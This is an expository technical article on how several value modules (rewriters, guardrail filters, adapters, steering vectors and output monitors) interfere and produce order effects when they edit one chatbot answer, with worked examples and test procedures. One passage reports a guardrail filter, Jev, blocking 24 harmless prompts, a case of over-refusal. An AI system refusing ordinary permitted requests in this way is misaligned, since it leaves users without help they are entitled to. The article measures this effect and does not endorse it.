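# Interference and order effects when several value modules edit one AI answer

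## What happens when several modules edit the same answer

Chatbots often combine the language model that drafts an answer with other components that shape it. A hospital that runs a chatbot may add a component that masks patients' names, another that checks claims against a drug database, another that softens the tone, and a small set of extra weights that makes the model less likely to give dangerous instructions. Each of these is a *value module*, a component that changes or blocks an answer to serve one value. The values here are privacy, accuracy, warmth and harmlessness.

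A module that works well alone may still interfere with another. The tone rewriter can soften a warning about alcohol until a patient no longer takes it as a warning. The name masker can mistake Allegra, an allergy drug, for a person's name and blank it out, and if it runs before the fact checker, the checker has no drug name to look up. Developers can easily miss such effects because they tend to build these tools separately. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues observed in *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) that methods for updating a trained language model have largely been developed independently, although in practice one model usually has to meet several requirements at once.

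### Where a module can act

A *rewriter* is a module that takes a complete answer and returns an altered one. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to do this, using examples that each contained a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. The rewriter receives the user's question and the main model's answer, then produces a new version. It doesn't change the main model, so the same rewriter could be used with 11 different models, including some that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. The version with 7 billion parameters raised harmlessness scores by an average of 23.8% across the 11 models. A rewriter can also be far simpler, such as a ten-line script that replaces phone numbers with asterisks.

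A *guardrail* is a check outside the model that passes, blocks or alters an input or an output. In NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, a guardrail can reject an answer or alter it, for instance by removing sensitive data. A guardrail that only passes or blocks is a *filter*. Filters are much easier to combine than rewriters because they don't change what they let through.

Filters still cause *over-refusal*, which means that harmless requests are refused or blocked. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a test of Jev, a filter placed in front of a language model. Jev blocked 517 prompts from a collection of harmful requests and 181 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe and harmless prompts. It also blocked 24 of the harmless prompts. The model behind it refused only three more, so nearly all the over-refusal came from the filter.

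Other modules change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. An *adapter* is a small set of added weights, trained for one purpose and attached to a fixed base model. The common form is the low-rank update, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves a weight matrix W₀ untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

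W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than both d and k. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, setting r to 4 cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can swap adapters by subtracting one from the weights and adding another.

*Model merging* combines the weights of separately trained models or adapters into one model without further training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast it with an ensemble, which runs several models side by side and pools their predictions. A merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the models merged into it. In the simplest methods, the developer subtracts the shared base model's weights from each trained model's weights, multiplies each difference by a chosen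 strength, and adds the results to the base. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, trained separate models for three values, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and then merged them.

The last place a module can edit the answer is inside the model while it is writing. At every layer, the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, its *activations*. A *steering vector* is a direction added to these activations to strengthen or weaken one trait. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer runs the model on pairs of examples, one showing the trait and one lacking it, and averages the differences between their activations. During generation, the developer replaces the model's activations h with h + αv, where v is that average difference and α sets the strength. No weights change, and the operator can switch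 the vector on or off at any time.

### In sequence, in parallel or as one edit

The same modules can be connected in different ways, so knowing which modules are used is not enough to determine what answer the user will get. Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues (2025) tried several arrangements of three rewriters in *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems*. One rewriter corrected facts, one fitted the answer to the user's profile, and one kept it coherent with the earlier conversation.

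In a *sequence*, each rewriter receives the text that the previous one produced. In a *parallel* arrangement, all three rewrite the original draft separately, and another model, the finalizer, combines their versions. In a *joint edit*, a single model rewrites the answer once, following one instruction that covers all three aspects. Only in a sequence can the rewriters be put in the wrong order. The parallel arrangement depends on how good the finalizer is, as Jeong and colleagues point out, and it needs an extra model call.

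Filters and detectors suit the parallel arrangement well. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail system that IBM has run internally since late 2023. Its detectors look for personal information, hateful language, health advice and other risks, all at the same time, and none receives the others' findings. A separate policy manager collects every finding and then passes the text, blocks it or masks part of it. This allows rules that no single detector could apply. For example, a policy can permit a person's name or mildly edgy language, but block a sentence that combines a name with any detected hate.

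Running modules in parallel is riskier when they change the text. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of its toolkit's documentation, warns that guardrails which alter the user's input can give wrong results in parallel, because the outcome may depend on which operation finishes first. It recommends running them in sequence instead. Parallel rewriters avoid this problem only if each one works on its own copy of the draft and an explicit later step selects what to keep. If two rewriters have changed the same sentence differently, that step must still choose one version or write a new one.

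The same choice exists inside the model. Training for one value and then for another is a sequence. Training a separate model for each value and merging the results is parallel, and training once on a mixture of data for all the values is a joint edit. Steering vectors act in sequence when added at successive layers and in parallel when summed at one layer. Ghasemi and colleagues' method is a joint edit because it computes one combined target direction for all the traits and turns the activations toward it in a single step.

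### Interference, order dependence and value conflict

At least three different faults can make a stack of modules give a bad answer, and they need different repairs. People tend to call all of them "conflicts" between modules.

*Interference* occurs when adding one module makes the answer worse on another module's value. Comparing the stack with and without the added module tests for this. *Order dependence* occurs when the same modules give a different final result in a different order, which can be tested by swapping them. Two modules *commute* if applying them in either order gives the same result. A *value conflict* occurs when no available answer satisfies every module. Swapping modules cannot reveal a value conflict, so someone has to look for an answer that satisfies them all and fail to find one, or show that none can exist.

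Steering vectors can interfere with each other even without an order effect or a value conflict. In a small Llama model, Ghasemi and colleagues found a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone, so the two point partly in opposite directions. Suppose an operator scales both to length 1 and adds them at the same layer. The total push along each vector's direction is then 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, or 55% of what that vector would give alone. Order has no effect because the sum is the same either way, and the values don't conflict because experts can write short answers. The 55% figure describes the vectors' geometry, but losses also appear in the model's behavior. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that when two vectors acted at once, the traits came through at least 15% more weakly under every combination method tested.

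Order dependence can be harmless. Suppose one rewriter adds a list of sources to the end of an answer and another adds a helpline number there. Whichever runs second puts its addition last, so the modules do not commute, but both additions appear in full in either order. A developer who counted every difference between orders as damage would be trying to fix something no user would notice.

A value conflict without interference or order effects is easiest to build from filters. Suppose the hospital sends replies to a pager, and one filter blocks every message longer than 50 characters, while another blocks every message that lacks a 60-character legal notice. No message can pass both, so the patient never gets an answer. The order of the filters makes no difference, since every message is blocked either way. There is also no interference, at least on the strict definition, because each rule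 holds as firmly as it did when its filter ran alone.

Real stacks usually show a mixture. Jeong and colleagues tested conversations that called for both facts and personal fit. Running the fact rewriter last, instead of the profile rewriter, lowered the score for engagingness from 2.85 to 2.66 out of 3 but raised the score for factual grounding from 0.56 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. These differences are modest, and the comparison covered only three of the six possible orders, but the results suggest that the better order depends on which value is measured.

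Steering can also become order-dependent when it goes beyond adding vectors at one layer. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which setting a second trait may partly undo the first. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) explains a related failure for vectors that act at successive layers. The developer derives each vector from an unsteered model. Once an earlier vector is active, later layers receive activations unlike those used to derive their vectors, so those vectors may no longer point toward their traits.

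Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations of methods for changing a model's weights, and scored the effect of order separately from how well the methods worked together. Order often mattered a great deal. But the methods edited single facts, compressed the model or removed hazardous knowledge, so the results don't directly show that adapters for honesty and warmth behave the same way.

### A disclaimer and a length limit

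An invented example shows how to distinguish the three faults. A chatbot drafts a 1,980-character answer. One module appends a 60-character disclaimer, and another enforces the messaging service's 2,000-character limit by cutting off any text beyond it. When each module runs alone, the first always delivers the disclaimer and the second always keeps the message within the limit.

If the cut comes last, the disclaimer first brings the text to 1,980 + 60 = 2,040 characters, and the cut then removes the final 40. The whole draft remains, but only the first 20 characters of the disclaimer do, perhaps "This is not medical ".

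When the disclaimer is added last, the draft is under 2,000 characters, so the cut removes nothing. The disclaimer then brings the message to 2,040 characters, 40 over the limit. Both orders show interference, but it affects the disclaimer in one and the length limit in the other.

The disclaimer and the limit are compatible. If the developer lowers the cut to 1,940 characters and then appends the 60-character disclaimer, the message comes to exactly 2,000 characters with the disclaimer whole. Since an answer can satisfy both modules, this is order dependence, with interference in both of the original orders, and not a value conflict.

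The length of the draft decides whether any of this shows:

| Draft length | Append, then cut at 2,000 | Cut at 2,000, then append | Cut at 1,940, then append |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 1,960 characters, disclaimer whole | 1,960 characters, disclaimer whole | 1,960 characters, disclaimer whole |
| 1,980 | 2,000 characters, 20 of the disclaimer left | 2,040 characters, 40 over the limit | 2,000 characters, disclaimer whole |
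| 2,300 | 2,000 characters, no disclaimer | 2,060 characters, 60 over the limit | 2,000 characters, disclaimer whole |

The two original modules give the same result in either order for drafts of up to 1,940 characters, so a developer who tested only on short answers would never find the fault. Order matters for longer drafts, and at 2,000 characters or more, the cut removes the entire disclaimer if the cut comes last.

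The order still matters after the limit is lowered. If the disclaimer is added before the answer is cut to 1,940 characters, the cut removes the last 40 characters of the 1,980-character draft and the whole disclaimer. The repair works because it both lowers the limit and fixes the order.

It also loses 40 characters of the draft. Suppose the hospital adds a third module, a completeness check that accepts a message only if it contains the draft word for word. The draft and the disclaimer together need 2,040 characters and the service allows 2,000, so no message can satisfy all three modules. This is a value conflict, and somebody must decide which rule to relax. If the check requires only that every fact in the draft survive, a rewriter that can state the same facts in 1,940 characters removes the conflict.

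## Working out in advance whether order can matter

A developer can often tell without running two modules whether swapping them could change the answer. The simplest case is when each module always returns the same output for the same input. We write f(x) for the text that module f returns when given text x. Modules f and g commute if f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) for every text x. A single text for which the two sides differ shows that they don't commute, as the 1,980-character draft did for the disclaimer and the length limit.

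If every pair of modules commutes, every order of the stack gives the same result, because repeated swaps of neighbours can turn any order into any other. For five modules, that means checking 10 pairs instead of 120 orders.

A quick way to find pairs that commute is to list what each module reads and what it changes. Two modules commute if neither changes anything the other reads or changes. A redactor that reads and changes only phone numbers and a checker that reads and changes only drug doses pass this test, provided that no dose looks like a phone number. The length limit and any module that adds or removes text fail it, because the limit depends on the length of the whole message. A pair that fails may still commute, so it needs further checking.

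### Repeated passes and cycles

A module f is *idempotent* if a second pass changes nothing, so that f(f(x)) = f(x) for every text x. A script that replaces phone numbers with asterisks is idempotent, because the first pass leaves no numbers to replace. A script that appends a disclaimer without checking whether one is already there is not idempotent, because each pass adds another copy.

Idempotence gives developers a cheap test for order trouble. Suppose f runs first and g second, so the finished answer is t = g(f(x)). If the two modules commute and f is idempotent, then running f once more gives

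f(t) = f(g(f(x))) = g(f(f(x))) = g(f(x)) = t

and nothing changes. So if running the first module again does change the finished answer, either that module isn't idempotent or the pair doesn't commute. Take a disclaimer script that first checks whether the whole disclaimer is already there. After the length limit has cut the disclaimer down to 20 characters, the script finds no complete disclaimer and adds another, which exposes the fault.

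A text that a module leaves unchanged is a *fixed point* of that module. An idempotent module reaches one in a single pass, but rewriters built on language models usually need several. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 edited the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times, each time starting from its previous version. The task was to make the writing clearer and more concise while preserving every claim and number. Each change was measured by edit distance, the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. With the temperature, which controls the model's randomness, set to zero, the average distance fell from 0.059 on the first pass to 0.0003 on the tenth. Every abstract reached a pass that changed nothing, after 2.6 passes on average, compared with 94% of abstracts at the default temperature.

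These fixed points were not quite permanent. At temperature zero, 8% of the abstracts changed on the tenth pass, although all had come through an earlier pass unchanged. This could not happen if the editor always gave the same output for the same input. At the default temperature, 44% changed on the tenth pass. Wu and colleagues therefore also used a looser test, which counts a text as settled when two passes in a row each have an edit distance below 0.02 and change the word count by less than 3%. Every abstract passed it. A developer can use this test to decide when to stop a loop, but deleting the word "not" from a long answer would also pass, so a module that guards accuracy or safety needs a check on meaning too.

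Two modules can each be idempotent and still *cycle*, repeatedly undoing each other's edits. Suppose a plain-language module expands "BP" to "blood pressure" and a brevity module shortens it again. Running either module twice in a row has the same effect as running it once, but if an operator alternates them until neither changes the text, the process never ends. If the operator stops after a set number of rounds, the wording depends on which module ran last.

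Cycles can also arise when a single language model rewrites its own output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-4o, to paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds. The texts soon alternated between two groups of similar versions. The same pattern appeared when models polished text, clarified it, made it more formal, or translated it back and forth, and when four models took turns paraphrasing. When the researchers required each paraphrase to differ from the previous two versions, the model settled into a cycle of three.

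The instructions may partly explain why the two experiments' results differ. A model told to paraphrase must change something, so it has no fixed point, whereas Wu and colleagues' editor could return an abstract unchanged. This can't be the whole explanation, because polishing also produced cycles in Wang and colleagues' tests. Still, letting a rewriter return an acceptable answer unchanged makes it possible for the text to settle.

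### Finding trouble where rules overlap

Many redactors and style checkers are lists of find-and-replace rules, and a developer can do more than test these on examples. *Term rewriting* is the theory of systems of replacement rules in computer science, and *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) sets out its basic terms. A system is *terminating* if it allows no endless chain of replacements. A *normal form* is a text to which no rule applies. A system is *confluent* if, whenever different replacements turn one text into two different texts, further replacements can turn both into the same text.

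In a confluent system that terminates, every text has exactly one normal form, so the rules can run in any order as long as they keep running until none applies. Commuting is a different condition. Two modules commute if one pass of each gives the same result in either order.

Checking confluence directly would mean following every chain of replacements from every possible text. *On Proving Confluence Modulo Equivalence for Constraint Handling Rules* (Christiansen and Kirkeby, 2016) describes two results that reduce this to a finite check. Max Newman proved in 1942 that a terminating system is confluent if, whenever two single replacements turn the same text into two different texts, further replacements can bring both to a common text. Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix showed in 1970 that only overlapping rules need this check. Rules that act on separate parts of a text give the same result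 in either order, but when two rules match overlapping parts, applying one may destroy the match for the other. The two texts that result from such an overlap form a *critical pair*. A terminating system is confluent exactly when both members of every critical pair can reach a common text, and a finite list of rules has only finitely many such pairs.

Suppose one privacy rule replaces "Dr. Allegra Smith" with "[doctor]", and another replaces "Allegra" with "[name]". Both apply to the doctor's full name, where the first gives "[doctor]" and the second gives "Dr. [name] Smith". Neither rule matches "Dr. [name] Smith", so the surname stays in the answer. The two results are a critical pair that cannot be joined, and the developer can find this leak without running any conversations. Adding a third rule that replaces "Dr. [name] Smith" with "[doctor]" fixes it, because the result is then "[doctor]"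 whichever rule is applied first.

Two teams can also keep separate lists. If each list is confluent alone and the two lists commute, the combined list is confluent, a result that *Operational methods in semantics* sets as an exercise. The lists commute if, whenever the first list can turn a text into b and the second can turn the same text into c, there is a text d that the second list can reach from b and the first can reach from c.

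Checking single steps is reliable only if the editing always terminates. Suppose a formality rule turns "Hi" into "Dear patient", a warmth rule turns it back, and a third rule locks whichever greeting it finds. Two runs that start from the same greeting and take different first steps can still reach the same result. For example, if one has locked "Hi" and the other has switched to "Dear patient", the second can switch back and lock "Hi" too. But if one run ends with "Hi" locked and another with "Dear patient" locked, no rule can reconcile them. The single-step check misses this because the first two rules can switch the greeting back and forth indefinitely.

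The method also needs rules whose effect depends only on the text they match. A length limit depends on everything else in the message, so an overlap that looks harmless in a short example can cause problems in a long one. Christiansen and Kirkeby met a similar problem in a programming language where some tests give one result on a blank variable and another once the variable has a value. Checking a finite list of critical pairs was no longer enough there, and some proofs had to cover infinitely many cases. A language-model rewriter has no list of rules, so a developer can use the theory only as a hint to look at the parts of an answer that two modules both handle.

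Requiring identical texts is often too strict. *Confluence modulo equivalence* requires only that the final results count as the same under a rule the designer chooses. In Christiansen and Kirkeby's main example, a program gathers items into a list that represents a set. It may finish with a then b or with b then a, but both lists represent the same set. Similarly, a designer can count two answers as the same if they differ only in the order of the list of sources and the helpline number at the end.

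The designer must then check that later modules treat equivalent texts alike. Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in whether the helpline or the sources come last. A module that limits length may cut off whichever comes last, so the two versions are no longer equivalent once that module is added.

### Reweighting answers or rewriting one

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the theory also has to cover probabilities. Two idealised kinds of module behave very differently under random sampling.

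Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y. A *reweighting* module assigns each answer a score r(y), multiplies the answer's probability by exp(r(y)), and rescales so that the probabilities again add up to 1. After the first module,

p₁(y) = p(y) · exp(r₁(y)) / Z₁

where Z₁ is the sum of p(y) · exp(r₁(y)) over all answers. The second module multiplies this by exp(r₂(y)) and rescales again. Z₁ is the same for every answer, so it cancels, leaving

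p₁₂(y) = p(y) · exp(r₁(y) + r₂(y)) / Z₁₂

The sum r₁ + r₂ is the same in either order, so the two modules always commute.

The modules can still interfere with each other. In the invented example below, an accuracy module multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 9, and a warmth module multiplies the probability of every warm answer by 3.

| Answer | Model alone | With accuracy module | With both, in either order |
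|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, blunt | 60% | 73.0% | 48.2% |
| Correct, warm | 20% | 24.3% | 48.2% |
| Wrong, blunt | 10% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Wrong, warm | 10% | 1.4% | 2.7% |

The accuracy module cuts the share of wrong answers from 20% to 2.7%. Adding the warmth module raises it to 3.6% because this model's warm answers are wrong more often than its blunt ones, and reordering the modules cannot remove that increase.

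A filter fits the same scheme if the system draws new answers until one passes. Its factor is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one it blocks. Two filters that together block every answer create a value conflict, since all the probabilities become zero and cannot be rescaled.

The argument holds only if the scores are fixed in advance. Suppose one module keeps the more accurate half of ten drafts and another then picks the warmest of those five. Whether a draft survives depends on the other drafts, and picking the warmest first would leave only one draft for the accuracy module. The argument also fails if a developer trains the second module on answers that the first has altered, since the second module's scores may then depend on which module came first.

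A random rewriter, by contrast, receives one text and may turn it into another. A *transition matrix* describes its behaviour, with the entry in row i and column j giving the probability that it turns answer i into answer j. If the row vector p lists the probabilities of the possible answers, running rewriter A and then B gives pAB, and the other order gives pBA. These can differ because matrix products generally depend on order. Reweighting is a special case in which the matrix, before rescaling, has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. Such a matrix scales each answer's probability without moving any of it to another answer. Diagonal matrices always commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order.

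### A warmth rewriter and a fact checker

In an invented example, two rewriters edit a blunt, correct answer. The warmth rewriter softens the answer but adds an error 20% of the time. The fact checker repairs 90% of errors, but half of its repairs make the answer blunt. Each rewriter leaves text unchanged if it already meets that rewriter's standard.

| Text received | Warmth rewriter returns | Fact checker returns |
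|---|---|---|
| Correct, blunt | 80% correct and warm, 20% wrong and warm | Same text |
| Correct, warm | Same text | Same text |
| Wrong, warm | Same text | 45% correct and blunt, 45% correct and warm, 10% same text |

If the warmth rewriter runs first, all the answers come out warm, but 20% are wrong. The fact checker then corrects nine tenths of the wrong ones, or 18% of all answers, and makes half of those blunt. The user gets a correct, warm answer 89% of the time, a correct but blunt one 9% of the time, and a wrong one 2% of the time.

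If the fact checker runs first, it has nothing to repair. The warmth rewriter then adds errors that go unchecked, so the user never gets a blunt answer but gets a wrong one 20% of the time.

Neither order is better on both values. If e is the harm from a wrong answer and b the harm from a blunt one, the average harm is 0.02e + 0.09b with the fact checker last and 0.20e with the warmth rewriter last. The fact checker should therefore go last unless a blunt answer is more than twice as bad as a wrong one, which is hard to believe for medical advice. The order makes no difference for a draft that is already correct and warm, because it comes out unchanged either way.

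Running the modules more than once changes the picture:

| Sequence | Wrong | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, facts | 2% | 9% |
| Facts, warmth | 20% | 0% |
| Warmth, facts, warmth | 3.8% | 0% |
| Warmth, facts, warmth, facts | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Neither rewriter changes an answer that is already correct and warm, so each further round makes such an answer more likely. This depends heavily on the warmth rewriter leaving warm answers alone. If it rewrites every answer and adds an error to 20% of the correct ones each time, the sequence warmth, facts, warmth gives 21.6% wrong answers instead of 3.8%. A developer with such a rewriter could add a simple check that sends it only blunt answers.

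Improving the repairs would help more than choosing either order. If the fact checker always kept the tone of the text it corrected, running it last would give 2% wrong answers and no blunt ones.

### Monitors that hold text back

Many guardrails can't rewrite text but can delay it. A chatbot that sends its answer sentence by sentence might hold each sentence until a monitor approves the text so far. Computer scientists study this kind of monitor under the name *runtime enforcement*. In *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (2022), Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues worked out when two monitors, each enforcing one property, do the same job as a single monitor enforcing both.

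Each monitor releases the longest opening stretch of the input that satisfies its property and holds the rest. Whatever it releases therefore satisfies the property, and an input that already satisfies the property passes through whole. The monitor cannot take back what it has released. The results cover *regular* properties, which a program with a fixed amount of memory can check as the input arrives.

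Two kinds of property matter most. If a text satisfies a *safety* property, in the technical sense, then so does every opening stretch of that text. "Never name a patient" is an example, because cutting a compliant text short can't introduce a name. Once a text satisfies a *co-safety* property, such as "Include the helpline number", it continues to satisfy it whatever is added to the end.

| Arrangement | Pairs of properties for which it matches one combined monitor |
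|---|---|
| In sequence | A safety property first and any regular property second, or two co-safety properties in either order |
| In parallel, releasing the stretch that both monitors would release | Two safety properties, or two co-safety properties |
| In parallel, releasing text only when both monitors release the same stretch | Any two regular properties |

The first row also means that two safety monitors can run in either order, since each may go first. A safety monitor should run before other kinds because later monitors can only shorten its output, and a shortened version still satisfies a safety property. The reverse order can fail. Suppose a helpline monitor releases a whole answer because the helpline number appears in the tenth sentence. A privacy monitor then detects a patient's name in the fifth sentence and releases only the first four, so the user never sees the number. If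 the privacy monitor runs first, the helpline monitor receives four sentences without the number and withholds them all, so the user gets nothing but neither property is broken.

An invented example shows why most pairs of regular properties cannot be enforced by running one monitor after the other. One monitor releases sentences only in pairs, so that each claim goes out with its source. Another releases them only in threes, because each instruction takes three sentences. Suppose four sentences have arrived. If the pairs monitor runs first, it releases all four and the threes monitor passes on three, which leaves a claim without its source. If the threes monitor runs first, it passes on three and the pairs monitor releases two, which breaks up an instruction. Releasing only the sentences that both monitors would release on their own gives three, which again breaks the pairs rule. Holding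 everything back until both monitors would release the same sentences satisfies both rules, but the user has to wait until the sixth sentence arrives.

Pinisetty and colleagues studied *predictive* monitors, which can release text early if every permitted continuation would satisfy their property. They proved that when two monitors run in sequence, designing the second around the first one's property gives exactly the same output as using an ordinary second monitor.

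Even the results for safety properties are weaker when the properties include time limits. Shankar and Pinisetty (2023), in *Serial Compositional Runtime Enforcement of Safety Timed Properties*, found that monitors for such properties don't compose in sequence in general. They do compose if a developer writes the properties to meet conditions given in the paper. One possible problem is that when a monitor delays a message, the next monitor receives it later, so an earlier check can break a rule such as "reply within five seconds."

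All these results concern monitors that hold text without altering it, so they don't apply to a module that masks a name mid-sentence or one that rewrites text to make it warmer.

### Rules with a most restrictive combination

A system can collect every rule that applies and calculate their combined effect before acting, instead of running the rules one after another. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, a checkpoint between an AI agent and the tools and databases it uses. The owner of the data writes one set of rules, and whoever deploys the agent may add more restrictive ones. For each request, the checkpoint turns these rules into a plan that determines whether the request may proceed, what the database receives and what comes back.

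Most of these rules have a *meet*, which is the loosest rule that still respects all of them:

| Kind of rule | How rules combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The strictest of deny, hold for approval, and permit | Permit and hold give hold |
| Search condition | Every condition must be true | Open cases, and ward 4, give open cases in ward 4 |
| Cap on records | The lowest cap | 250 and 100 give 100 |
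| Allowlist of fields | Only fields on every list | "Name, dose, date" and "dose, date, ward" give "dose, date" |

Order doesn't matter when rules are combined with a meet, because swapping the rules, grouping them differently or repeating one gives the same result. Some ways of merging adapters give different results when the adapters are grouped differently. Millstone and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, the order in which rules match a request doesn't affect the plan. They also proved that once the owner's rules permit a request, adding a restriction can never give the agent more access. A new permission from the owner, however, can widen access.

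A search condition must apply to the whole search, even if the original search contains an "or". A developer could easily break this rule by adding "and ward 4" to the end of "urgent or open". Many query languages would interpret the result as "urgent, or open and in ward 4", and return urgent cases from every ward. The checkpoint must refuse the request if it can't guarantee that the condition will apply to the whole search.

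The stages of the plan also run in a fixed order. The checkpoint selects records before it removes fields, because a rule that keeps only records from ward 4 can't work once another rule has deleted the ward field. Rules can run in any order only within the same stage.

Masks on free text have no meet in general. Suppose one mask hides all but the last four digits of a 16-digit card number, and another hides all but the first six. Neither is stricter than the other, because each reveals digits that the other hides. Whichever runs first destroys the 16-digit pattern that the second needs to match, so the digits the agent receives depend on the order.

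Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement handles such masks with a fixed three-part procedure. First, the checkpoint sorts the masks into a *canonical order* using a key specified in the data's description, so their listed order has no effect. Some products document a run order, which serves a similar purpose.

The second is that full redaction overrides partial masking. Without this rule, a mask that keeps the last four digits of a card number could run first. The full redaction would then no longer match the number, and the last four digits would stay visible.

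Third, placeholders must be *inert*, meaning the replacement text can't trigger a later mask. If one mask replaces a patient's name with "Jane Doe", the next may match that as a name and replace it again. Using a placeholder that no mask matches avoids this.

This procedure makes the result repeatable, but a different sorting key could still give a different text, so someone has to choose the key with care. The procedure also can't guarantee that the masks find every secret. Millstone and colleagues exclude partial masks from their proof that added restrictions never widen access, and they guarantee a value's absence from the response only when the checkpoint removes or fully redacts its field.

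## Measuring interference and order dependence

Language-model rewriters, adapters and steering vectors have no list of rules to check, so developers have to run the stack and score the answers.

### A test procedure

The developer first chooses a measure, scored from 0 to 1, for each module's value. For the hospital chatbot, these could be the share of answers that reveal no patient's name, the share of claims that match the drug database, and a warmth rating. One more measure should track over-refusal, since a stack that blocks every answer would score perfectly on privacy.

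The developer then runs the same prompts through the model with no modules, with each module alone, and with each pair of modules in both orders. The developer scores every stack on every measure, including the measures for modules not in that stack.

| Stacks | Number for n modules | Number for five modules |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 1 | 1 |
| Each module alone | n | 5 |
| Each pair, in both orders | n(n − 1) | 20 |
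| All modules, in every order | n! | 120 |

With five modules, the first three rows cover 26 stacks. Testing these on 200 prompts takes 5,200 answers, while testing all 120 orderings of the five modules would take 24,000.

The runs with pairs of modules show interference and order dependence. The single-module runs also show side effects, such as a warmth rewriter that lowers accuracy on its own.

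The prompts must lead to answers that both modules in a pair would edit. A test of the length limit, for example, needs some questions with long answers.

### The interaction contrast

Let f(A,B) be the score on one measure when A runs first and B second. The *interaction contrast* is

f(A,B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

The interference measure compares the pair's score with the score it would have if the two modules' separate effects added up. Zero means the effects add up, and a negative value means the pair scores lower than it would if they did.

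In one example, Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied both MEMIT and Wanda to a model. MEMIT writes corrected facts into a model's weights. Wanda shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero, in this case a quarter of them. They measured edit success, or how well the model gives the corrected answers.

| Applied to the model | Edit success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | .02 |
| MEMIT alone | .89 |
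| Wanda alone | .02 |
| MEMIT, then Wanda | .70 |
| Wanda, then MEMIT | .95 |

The contrast is .70 − .89 − .02 + .02 = −.19 with MEMIT first and .95 − .89 − .02 + .02 = +.06 with Wanda first. Only the first term, the score for that order, changes, so the contrasts differ by the same amount as the scores, .25.

The contrast can be negative even when two modules together do better than either alone. Suppose a safety adapter alone raises the share of safe answers from .60 to .95, a filter alone raises it to .90, and together they raise it to .98. The contrast is .98 − .95 − .90 + .60 = −.27, because the modules fix many of the same answers and no score can exceed 1. Developers should therefore also calculate f(A,B) − f(A) on A's own measure, which is negative only if adding B lowers A's score. This difference is +.03 for the safety adapter and −.19 for MEMIT followed by Wanda.

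### Separating real effects from noise

Two runs of the same stack can give different scores because of random sampling. Running each stack several times shows the size of these differences, called the *noise floor*. If three runs of one stack score .81, .84 and .82 on warmth, a gap of .02 between two orders is no evidence that order matters.

Ignoring the sign of the gap between two orders' scores makes noise look like an effect. If the two orders are equally good and each score has a standard error of s, the average absolute gap is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, assuming normally distributed errors and independent runs. With a standard error of .02, a developer would measure an average "order effect" of about .02 where none exists. Keeping the sign is safer, as is comparing the gap with the gaps between repeated runs of one order.

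Testing many pairs creates false alarms too. Five modules make 10 pairs, and scoring each on five measures gives 50 comparisons between orders. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three would appear significant by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags at or below a chosen limit. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than the chosen limit times its rank divided by m. It then flags that result and every result before it.

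Averages can also hide an order effect. Suppose running the modules in one order leaks a name on 5 prompts out of 100, and running them in the other order leaks a name on 5 different prompts. Both orders score .95, but the choice between them changes the outcome for 10 prompts. To detect this, the developer can count the prompts on which the two orders get different verdicts and compare that count with how often two runs of the same order disagree.

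### Results from 417 combinations

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested both orders of many pairs of interventions, mainly on Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The 417 combinations, up from 310 in an earlier version of their paper, involved ten methods of three kinds:

- Knowledge editing changes single facts. The methods were MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, scored on ten batches of 50 edits.
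- Compression makes the model smaller. Wanda and SparseGPT *prune* it by setting weights to zero, while GPTQ and AWQ *quantize* it by storing each weight in fewer bits.
- Unlearning removes hazardous knowledge. The methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU, scored on 3,260 four-choice questions about biological and cyber threats. A model that has forgotten everything relevant would get about 25% right by guessing.

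They summarised each pair with two numbers. If the two orders score s₁ and s₂ on a measure where higher is better, then

order-free error = 1 − max(s₁, s₂)

order sensitivity = |s₁ − s₂|

*Order-free error* is how far the better order's score falls below a perfect score. *Order sensitivity* is the difference between the two orders' scores. When the researchers vary a setting such as the amount of compression, each order's scores form a curve. Order-free error is then the area above the higher curve, and order sensitivity is the area between the curves.

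The paper's printed formula for order-free error has a minimum where the one given here has a maximum. The researchers must have used the maximum, because their text describes the area above the maximum of the two curves and their tables fit only that reading. For example, gradient ascent combined with LoRA editing has an order-free error of .00 and an order sensitivity of 1.0 on edit success, so one order must score 1 and the other 0. The printed formula would give an error of 1 for those scores.

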